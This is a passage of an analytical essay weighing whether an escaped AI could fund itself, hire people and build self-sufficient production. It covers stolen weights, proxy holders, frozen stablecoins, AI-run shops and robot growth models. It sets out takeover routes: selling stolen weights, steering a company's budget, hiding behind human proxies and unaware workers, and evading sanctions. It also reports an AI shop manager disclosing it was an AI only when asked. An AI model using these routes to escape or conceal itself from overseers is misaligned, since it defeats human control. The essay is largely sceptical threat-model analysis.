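To estimate what a competitor called Beta would pay for the weights, Xu assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the trillion dollars spent on training. Competition from Beta would halve the available profits, and Beta would expect to win 10% to 50% of the market. Xu concludes that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from these assumptions (half of $1 trillion, times 10%), but the upper figure should be $750 billion (half of $3 trillion, times 50%). $1.5 trillion is the result without the halving.

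Even $50 billion is about eight times the Binance theft and would pay for two chip factories. This is the best reason to think an escaped AI might get much more money than any thief or vending machine has.

The profit estimate is probably too high, though. Another reader of the post objected that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, since each can undercut the other until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Today's market shows signs of that pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

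Xu's case for such a large market relies on an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that would only transform it. Investors would therefore invest heavily in AI early, and the market for it would become a sizeable part of the world economy. But the same reasoning implies that several developers would have models only months behind Alice. Their models would make the stolen weights less valuable and could also help defend against Alice.

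Alice would also need a buyer willing to take stolen property from an escaped AI. Xu acknowledges that legal enforcement and distrust could put Beta at a disadvantage, but suggests that Beta might be in a country that export controls had cut off from Alpha's technology. Such a buyer is easy to imagine, but once it had the weights, it would have no further need to pay Alice, and it would have its own copies to study and control.

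### Who would own the money

In most legal systems, people and organisations can own property but an AI system cannot. Courts in the United States and Britain have also refused to let patents name an AI as the inventor. An AI would therefore need a person or company to hold any bank account, lease or patent in their own name, and it could not sue if the holder kept the money.

The defender answers that companies also need people to sign contracts and act for them, and they manage this every day. An AI could advise the directors of an ordinary company, who might not know that their adviser was an AI. People who knew they were holding assets for an AI would still have a reason to stay honest if they expected to earn more by continuing than by taking the assets.

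Hiring people to hold the AI's money works best for small sums. Someone who earns $200,000 a year has little reason to risk the job by stealing $50,000, but a very good reason to steal $5 billion. The AI could spread its money among many people, but each additional person might reveal the arrangement.

An AI already working inside a company could instead influence how the company spends its money. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An AI that could steer 1% of a budget that size would direct about $9 billion, more than the thieves took from Binance. But the company would still own the purchases and could take them back.

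### Frozen accounts

The Binance theft shows how quickly companies can freeze money when they want to. Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of a dollar. After requests from Binance and the US government, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its coin in 30 minutes and Circle froze $1.1 billion of its coin (Weeks and Kharif, 2026, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*). The two companies' main coins make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, and each company can block any address from sending or receiving its coin.

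Until recently, Circle generally waited for a court order before freezing funds, and the order could come too late to matter. How quickly funds are frozen therefore depends on what companies choose to do, and a single large theft seems to have made them act faster.

A defender of the argument can reply that more than half the money was not frozen. Greig reports that several platforms said they were decentralised and could not block transactions. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said about half the money had moved so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult. An AI that expected to lose half of what it stole could steal twice as much to make up for the loss.

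The AI could also earn its money honestly. This is much safer than theft, because nobody has a reason to ask a bank to freeze a profitable software company's account. But it takes years, and even a successful AI company may spend most of its revenue on computers. Theft is fast enough for the quickest takeover scenarios, but it alerts everyone, and much of the money becomes unusable because victims notice the loss and ask for a freeze within minutes.

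### Prices that rise and sellers who refuse

A buyer who wants a lot of something at once usually pays more for it. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term commitments, which, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under its multi-year deals. An AI in a hurry would bid against companies like Anthropic for the same machines. Large sales also push prices down, so a thief who quickly sells billions in cryptocurrency may get less than the market price.

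Paying more may not get an AI more advanced chips. NIST reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do the calculations in AI data centres, so TSMC could cut off most of the supply by refusing to sell. New factories also take a long time to start producing. According to the City of Phoenix, TSMC has finished building its second Arizona factory but does not expect volume production there until 2027.

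Defenders answer that the AI can avoid crowded markets. It could buy slowly, use older chips, or order goods from ordinary factories with spare capacity, where a few hundred million dollars would hardly affect prices. It might also find ways to run on much less computing power. These are good answers for an AI that can wait, though waiting gives its competitors time to improve.

Being discovered would hurt the AI more than rising prices would, because governments could then forbid anyone to trade with it. Banks and large manufacturers would mostly obey, since they could lose far more by defying the ban than by giving up one customer.

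Defenders of the argument can point to sanctioned states that still buy what they need. Russia has been under heavy sanctions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, yet SIPRI estimates that its military spending rose by 5.9% in 2025, to $190 billion. Some sellers will deal with almost anyone for a high enough price.

But Russia can tax a large population, sell its own oil and order weapons from factories on its own territory. Most of its military spending goes to people who live under its laws and accept its currency. An AI with a few billion dollars held in other people's names would have none of these advantages when the sanctions began, unless it had already spent the money on factories it could protect.

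## Checking whether hired people would do the work

The machines and buildings an AI has paid for still need people to run them, at least until robots can. The third step of the argument is that an AI without a body can find those people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask its users for help. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Karnofsky's lone AI needs only a few human allies to get started, who would rent property and sign contracts.

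Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have already gotten people to act without trying to. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. A language model also caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. But complaining online or wasting an evening is a much smaller sacrifice than doing a job for months, and far smaller than risking prison.

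### AI systems as employers

The most detailed evidence on paid work comes from Andon Labs, which made the simulated vending machine and also puts agents in charge of real shops. In 2025 one of Anthropic's Claude models ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic explains that the model could research products and set prices, but had to email Andon Labs to get someone to restock the fridge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* concluded that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". With better tools, the office shop later became good at ordinary trade, but Anthropic found that employees could still exploit it if they tried.

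In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. Sometimes it told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. By August it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking shelves. A second agent, which runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, recruited a barista without human help, from the advertisement to the job offer (Fortune, 2026).

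Finding staff for ordinary jobs was therefore easy, but managing them was harder. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese report, says that the two agents approved all 26 leave requests. One approval closed the San Francisco shop for a day, because Luna insisted that the employee go to a friend's graduation when nobody else could work. Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month. Local law forbids working seven days in a row, so the researchers had to step in.

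In August Luna dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that when someone at Andon Labs prompted Luna to review the staff handbook, it first recommended a formal warning and agreed to the dismissal only after more prompting. Accounts differ on whether it had already warned the employee. The Next Web says it had issued warnings for months, while Huxiu says it never sent a formal one, although its staff were late a total of 27 times. One of Andon Labs' founders thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

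By then the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale. It had also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

Most of these mistakes are poor evidence about an AI that could attempt a takeover. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model at the time, and a better model or memory system may fix its forgetfulness. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (December 2026) shows a screen in the shop that lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the current model.

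The terms of employment matter more, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and reviews important decisions. They took jobs with a company that would pay them whatever Luna did, so their willingness to work is little evidence of whether people would rely on an AI that nobody backed. But the takeover argument doesn't depend on people doing that. An AI that had a company to hire through could offer the same kind of contract, and these employees kept working although they knew that an AI ran the shop.

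### Marketplaces where agents post tasks

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) gives the site's own figure of 539,000 workers after two weeks, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 776,000. But registering is free, and when the site claimed over 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes's *Rent-a-Human*. Landes puts the pay at $5 to $500 an hour. One agent offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office, and 30 people applied, but the job was still not done.

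The best study of the tasks is *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which collected every listing that a set of searches returned on 31 May. Removing advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks left 779, nearly all from RentAHuman. Almost half (48.5%) required the worker to do something in the physical world, such as an errand or research fieldwork. Workers were asked for a photograph as proof in more than a third of the tasks, and for proof of identity in 31%.

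Very few of the customers seem to have been AI agents. The site labelled 676 of the requesters' listings as human and 72 as coming from an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 account names. The labels are unverified, so some may be wrong in either direction. Listings with the agent label involved physical action more often (75% against 45%), as one would expect, since AI agents have no bodies. But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, so a few requesters with similar needs could account for much of the difference.

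YeckehZaare could not observe whether anyone finished a task or received the money, so nobody can give a completion rate. About half of the listings had at least one application, and 404 were marked "cancelled", which could mean many things. The figures do suggest that there is no shortage of willing people. There were about a thousand sign-ups for each listing in the audit, and two competing sites had almost no tasks.

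*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* argues that such sites matter for security because software can use them directly, which removes much of the effort of recruiting people for harmful physical tasks. Recruiting them used to require slow, personal channels. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, accepts that early measurements found both automated use and abuse, but says researchers must repeat them on other sites and over longer periods before anyone can say how common either is.

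Workers also have reasons to be wary of such a customer. JURIST points out that labour law was not written for employers that are not legal persons. The site holds payments in escrow, which protects workers from some of the risk. Workers' dislike of taking requests from an AI may be harder to overcome. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people at the company really dislike it when a colleague's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do for the colleague. If people at an AI company feel this way, others probably do too, though a wage would outweigh much of the dislike.

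### How many people an AI would need

An AI that could explain every task as it came up would not have to hire experts. Cotra discusses an extreme case with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra asks whether a population of AIs could sustain itself with a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AIs told them what to do. Lee agrees that something like this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing. But he doubts that they would put up with it, and he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers.

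The gap is partly because Cotra and Lee were imagining different situations. Cotra says her thousand people would work alongside millions of robots and do only the tasks left over, like the people who still pick things up and put them down in a highly automated factory. Lee's first answer seems to leave out these robots. He says that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could manage with robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

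Lee still rejects her number after she explains it. He expects robots to do 99% of many jobs, but a person will have to be on site to do the last 1%. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI's economy needs as much physical work as 10 million full-time employees could do, and robots do 99% of it. The remaining 1% would keep 100,000 people busy if they could move instantly to wherever the work was. But if the economy has 200,000 separate sites that each need one person present at all times, it needs 840,000 people, because covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people per site. Most of them would spend most of their time waiting. At 4.2 people per site, a thousand people could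 cover about 240 sites.

Many sites could wait a day for a travelling repair crew, which would sharply reduce the total, and an AI could design its industry to use fewer sites and materials than ours does. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Lee thinks companies will keep finding it cheaper to pair a specialised machine with a person. Both think AI depends on many people today, and Cotra guesses the number is in the tens of millions. She would like someone to count these people properly and track how the number changes. She and Lee disagree about how fast it will fall, which depends on when they expect AI to become self-sufficient.

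At $50,000 a year each, a thousand workers would cost $50 million a year, which a moderately successful business could afford. Ten million would cost $500 billion a year, more than seven times Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace. An AI that needed that many people could not employ them itself. It would have to buy what they made from their current employers, which would work only while those employers were willing to sell.

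The earpiece would also make the workers dependent on a connection, because people who follow instructions without understanding their jobs have to stop when the manager disappears. Two staff members from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division visited Luna's shop in June, when Luna was offline. The employee there could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it, and buying two mugs took about two weeks of emails.

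### Workers who did not know the purpose

An earpiece could supply skill, but it wouldn't make people willing to help with something they opposed. Defenders of the argument can answer that workers need not know what they are helping with, and can cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. The United States spent about $2 billion building the first atomic bombs, with a workforce that peaked at about 130,000. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium. Most learned what the machines were for in August 1945, when they heard that a bomb had destroyed Hiroshima.

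The project shows that a very large group of people can do skilled, exacting work without most of them knowing its purpose. It is much weaker evidence that a private buyer could arrange this, because the employer was a government at war. It could take land, order the residents to leave, and imprison people under the Espionage Act for revealing secrets. The project also had priority over other buyers of scarce materials, and when copper for its magnets ran short, the Treasury lent it thousands of tons of silver.

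A private buyer can offer a supplier more money but cannot force the supplier to serve it first. Courts generally will not punish staff for reporting a crime, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements.

The government could also stop outsiders from investigating. In 1943, a Senate committee looking into waste in military spending began asking about the project's huge plants. The secretary of war asked its chairman, Harry Truman, to stop, and he did. A company buying land and equipment on that scale would have no cabinet official to ask investigators to stop.

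The workers also had little reason to object. They knew they were working for their own government in a war that most of them supported, and they trusted it to have a good purpose. Some of those who did know the purpose acted on their own judgment. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. A state with all these powers could not stop its own scientists from leaving or leaking secrets, so an AI would probably have more trouble controlling the people it hired.

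### Ordinary business and a known attack

People who work for an employer notice things and talk about them, and they can quit or go to the police. A large workforce makes it very likely that someone will. Let p be the chance that a worker who has seen something alarming reports it within a year, and n the number of such workers. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

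1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each worker independently has only a 0.1% chance of reporting the work, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with 100 workers, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. But a single report may not persuade anyone, and even if it does, the authorities may take a long time to act.

Defenders reply that n would stay small because most of the work would be ordinary business. Someone who unloads lorries or assembles robots for a profitable company has nothing alarming to report, even if an AI makes the decisions. The staff of Luna's shop, for example, sell books and candles. This is a good answer, and it means that the honesty of individual workers gives little protection early on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly says that marketplace filters must consider combinations of tasks that each look harmless. That job falls to people who can see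 many transactions at once, such as marketplace operators, banks and regulators.

The reply is weaker when the AI needs things that ordinary businesses do not buy. Workers who make weapons know what they are making, and most governments require a licence to make or export weapons. People take such jobs willingly, but for customers they believe to be lawful.

The argument that hired people would do the work fails completely once a government has identified the AI as an attacker. Everyone who handles the lorries and robots then knows whom they are working for. Police can close the site and arrest the managers, and a worker who stays risks prison for wages that a bank may not pay. None of the shops or marketplaces has tested how people behave in that position. Some would surely stay, because they were frightened, believed in the AI's cause or expected it to win.

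Whether those few would be enough depends on how many people the AI would need, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. If it still needed tens of millions, it could not survive a general refusal. If it already had millions of working robots and needed only a thousand people, it would need one willing person in every eight million.

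## Checking whether contracted factories could grow into independent production

An AI with millions of working robots would need very few human helpers, but it would first have to get them. The fourth step of the argument is that the AI could start by paying existing factories and end up with production that grows by itself.

### Buying machines and owning what makes them

An AI that wanted 10,000 humanoid robots could buy them from a company that already sells them. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1. At that price, the order would cost $135 million, about 2% of what thieves took from Binance in October 2026. The AI could also hire a contract manufacturer to build robots to its own design. These would suit its needs better, but the factory's owner, staff and suppliers could still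 stop work. Output would grow without anyone else's agreement only if the AI owned the mines, power plants and factories, and its machines could build more machines.

Robots wear out, and contracted factories can cancel orders. Once governments turned against the AI, it would have only the machines already delivered and whatever it could make with them. To take over, the AI therefore needs either control of every stage of production or people who keep supplying it because they are paid, deceived or afraid.

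Cotra gives a strict test for the first of these. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to repair power plants and buildings just to stay switched on, and to grow it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations for them. If people had kept the work of running power plants for themselves, even an AI that knew how to do it might be unable to build the necessary robots before the power failed.

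Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control without being self-sufficient, while people still did important physical jobs for them, much as rulers have depended on farmers.

No industry is close to passing Cotra's test. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that if people stopped working in any major sector today, its output would fall to zero, however many machines it had. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could just about keep a sector going by themselves, and she expects AI research to reach it before chip and power production do.

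### How fast a stock of robots can grow

Let N be the number of robots, b the number of new robots that each one helps to build in a year, and L the number of years a robot lasts on average. Each year the stock gains bN robots and loses N ÷ L. It therefore grows at the rate

r = b − 1/L,

and doubles every ln 2 ÷ r years. If b is smaller than 1/L, the robots break faster than they can replace themselves.

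| How long a robot lasts | b needed to keep the stock constant | b needed to double every year | b needed to double every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 52.7 | 54.8 |
| Three months | 4 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| One year | 1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Five years | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

If robots last only a week, each must contribute new robots at a rate of more than 52 a year for the stock to grow. If they last five years, the stock can double annually with each robot contributing slightly less than one new robot a year.

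Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13.3 doublings. That is about 13.3 years if the number of robots doubles every year, and 3.3 years if it doubles every three months. Both would be fast by the standards of industrial history, but governments would have much more time to react if growth took 13 years.

The number b has to count all the work behind a robot, including its share of the mining, smelting and factory building. Final assembly is a small part of that work, and the difficulty lies in producing everything the assembly factory takes in. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. That is 83 to 250 robots per worker per year. If assembly were the only work involved, even robots that broke after a week could replace themselves,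 provided they worked as well as people.

Current output is tiny by comparison. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Other counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists totals of 19,100, over 22,000 and, for Chinese companies alone, over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that puts the Chinese figure above 40,000.

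At the third-quarter pace in Counterpoint's data, the world makes about 64,000 humanoid robots a year, so our AI's order for 10,000 would take up about two months of global output. With 100 million robots that each last five years, the AI would need output of about 90 million a year to keep its fleet doubling annually, roughly 1,400 times the present pace.

Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. More importantly, people and ordinary machines build these robots. In the model, b is still close to zero, and the stock is growing from an outside supply. If that supply stayed at 64,000 a year, the stock would level off at 64,000 × L, which is 320,000 robots if they last five years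 and only about 1,200 if they last a week. Rapid growth in sales therefore doesn't show that the robot industry could expand without people.

### Converting car factories

The usual answer to these small numbers is that the world already has an enormous industry making machines of similar complexity. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman compares the robot industry, which makes hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, with the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in more than $2 trillion. He says that if car factories switched to making robots and kept their total output by mass the same, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at an assumed 1,500 kilograms each weigh as much as a billion robots at 90 kilograms each.

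Shulman's scenario begins after AI has greatly improved itself and can direct each stage of the work. At first people do the manual work, following the AI's instructions, and robots take over as their numbers grow. He expects the industry to double in less than a year at first, and in months later on. A company today may spread the cost of a factory over ten years of output, but an industry that doubles every year has to recover most of it in the first year, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman thinks mass production, better designs and the disappearance of most wages would offset this.

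Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors use the same idea in their AI 2027 scenario, in which converted car factories eventually make about a million robots a month.

Estimating a car factory's potential robot output by mass gives a high number. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, and from the plans for RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory owned by Agility, they estimate 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. If that holds, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 54 million robots a year, about 5% of Shulman's billion. RoboFab is small and new, so later factories will probably use their space better, but they would have to improve a great deal to reach a billion.

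Components could hold production back before floor space does. Each major joint of a humanoid robot has a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if they were used for nothing else. Building a billion humanoids in a year would take 2,000 times today's output. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand production 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are already plentiful.

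In the past, converting factories and building new ones has taken months to years. An American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months, and Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best and usually more than two years in the West. During the Second World War, growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with government funding.

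Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027 and demand becomes almost unlimited. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The AI 2027 scenario has a million a month, or 12 million a year, which is slightly above their plausible range. They assume that people are in charge throughout and mostly leave out robots building robots, so someone who expects faster growth can fairly call the estimate conservative. But they also assume that investors, suppliers and governments want the robots, which a hidden buyer could not count on.

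Tesla's experience shows how hard it can be to start producing robots, even for a carmaker. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Tesla was installing its first production lines for the Optimus robot in a building that used to make cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Optimus the hardest product the company had ever tried to scale up, because all its parts were new and it had no existing supply chain. Eighteen months earlier, he had predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. As of mid-2026, Tesla had not disclosed any verified units from the new line.

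### Growth of a whole automated economy

Even a complete robot factory needs steel, electricity and machine tools, so a better estimate has to include the industries that supply them. Forethought, a research organisation, calls such rapid growth an "industrial explosion". In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe AI first directing human workers and then replacing them with robots. They estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, as do several others who assume full automation. Later, much smaller machines might copy themselves as quickly as living things do. A reader objected to treating biology as the upper limit on that speed, arguing that evolution did not select for the fastest possible replicator.

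Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that fast-breeding organisms prove some physical things can double very fast, but calls them weak evidence on their own about what AI could build.

The most detailed calculation is by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Binder then replaces human labour with robots and computers, and finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything it made. The growth rate of that mix is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who first worked out how to calculate it.

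Take the simplest case, with a single product. Suppose a set of machines makes only more machines, and each year produces 80% of its own value in new ones after paying for materials and replacing worn parts. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months. Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of products at once.

He assumes a robot costs $30,000, lasts as long as other equipment and can do any physical job, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If factories run around the clock, except for realistic maintenance pauses, the economy doubles in about 0.88 years. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and fuel raises this to 1.2 years. If people also consume a share of output economists consider typical, the doubling time is about 2.2 years. Without those other adjustments, but with robots and computing ten times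 as expensive, it is 1.5 years.

The price of robots hardly matters. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The whole economy takes much longer to double because each robot also needs its share of factories, mines and power stations.

All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that after full automation, electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two more to double again. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

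These are good reasons to reject the idea that materials or factories would make rapid growth impossible, but they give much less support to the claim that it will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made this criticism, and Binder himself writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't occur. He argues that full automation will follow once AI can do all cognitive work, because such an AI could also control a robot.

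Some tasks might not be automated for a long time, but Binder thinks this would cause only a limited delay. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This reply is strong when the economy belongs to people, but weaker for a misaligned AI, because the released workers would have to be willing to help it.

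### Solar panels that pay for themselves in days

Binder has also asked how fast growth could become with better technology. Energy matters here because every other industry needs it and power stations take a long time to generate as much energy as went into them. With current methods, an economy powered by solar panels needs about 1.6 years to recover what it puts into generating electricity.

In the fourth part of the series, he designs the lightest solar power system he thinks engineers could build. Today's panels contain a lot of material that protects them from the weather for 25 years. In an economy that doubles in weeks, a panel that lasts one year returns more than went into making it, so he removes most of that material. In the growth model, a doubling time of 16 days means r is about 16 a year, and losing the stock once a year lowers that rate by only 1. A short life therefore hardly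 slows growth if a panel returns what went into it within days, though it would be ruinous for a robot that makes few copies.

With overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. Binder then adds the energy to build the factories and the time to process materials and complete construction. In his four versions, the shortest possible doubling time ranges from about 9 to 23 days.

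This work is the only public example Epoch AI could name of exploratory engineering, the study of whether known physics would permit a future technology, that also makes explicit assumptions about AI. It assumes abundant robot labour and a kind of panel that nobody yet makes at scale, so it describes how a mature robot economy might grow but doesn't explain how an AI could get its first factory. It also covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and metals could probably keep up, but that vehicles, robots and chips might be slower, because they need longer supply chains and he cannot work out their limits from physics as easily. The design would also use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings of present world power, although he expects substitutes or new sources.

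Quoting "doubling in weeks" as the growth rate of an AI's factories therefore treats a limit on one part of the system as a forecast for the whole system.

### Hands and repairs

Timothy B. Lee gives more weight to the robots themselves. In his conversation with Cotra, he says robots can walk and dance because those are largely problems of physics, but picking something up without crushing it is much harder. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely in many directions and heals after a cut. He suspects that steel and plastic machines may never match it at some tasks, just as no aircraft can land on a branch like a bird.

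Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their control software than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. Some evidence supports her view. In XDOF's tests with real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. Binder adds that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld using a hook with two rigid fingers. Factories can also adapt to robots by mounting a tool directly on an arm instead of giving the robot a hand to hold it. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

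He is more worried about reliability. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A robot isn't worth using if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory.

His example corresponds to the first row of the growth table, but the comparison is slightly unfair because replacing one motor takes much less work than building a new robot. Suppose a repair takes a fiftieth as much work as a new robot. Repairing a robot once a week then takes only slightly more work over a year than replacing it once, and growth could still be rapid. How often something breaks therefore matters less than how much work repairs take and whether robots can do them. Lee is right that nobody has yet shown good numbers for either.

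Lee has also seen robots that work well spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. At the time, they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no obvious breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Once someone has a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

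Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He says he would for manufacturing and cost, but not for repairability, which he compares to the last few percentage points of self-driving software. Those took far longer than people expected.

### Chips and know-how that nobody wrote down

Every robot and every copy of an AI runs on chips, which have the most concentrated supply chain of all. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the blogger dnhkng, argues that this would make a superintelligence depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years. Advanced chips require machines that print patterns using extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. According to the essay, the technology took 17 years to develop. A factory that uses the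 machines takes three to five years to build.

Chip production depends on the staff's tacit knowledge as well as the equipment. dnhkng compares TSMC and Samsung, which use the same ASML machines. In 2025, over 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the difference to years of experience that never went into a database, such as knowing that one machine runs slightly hot. Samsung has been trying to catch up since about 2018. TSMC had American engineers for its Arizona factory train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months.

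Lee makes the same point by imagining that everyone in the chip industry vanished but left behind their machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again.

The comparison between TSMC and Samsung is good evidence that money, equipment and engineers do not guarantee success. An AI that seized a chip factory and lost its staff would probably do badly for some time. But the comparison is weaker evidence that the delay would last at least ten years. Samsung still makes working chips at a 50% yield, and an AI facing a shortage would accept a yield that a company competing for customers could not. ASML spent its 17 years inventing a technology that now exists. An AI could also make older kinds of chips, or use the chips it already had until they failed. dnhkng's figures are second-hand, and the essay gives no calculation to show how these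 delays lead to an estimate of 10 to 20 years.

Cotra replies to Lee that automating chip engineers' work would be very profitable, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so she expects companies to train AI systems on the engineers' know-how. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. Lee doubts that automation would help chip factories as much as she thinks. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there for when something breaks, which is when tacit knowledge matters most.

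Her first reply depends on people teaching AI systems what they know while they still trust those systems. If an AI turned hostile too early, people would stop teaching it.

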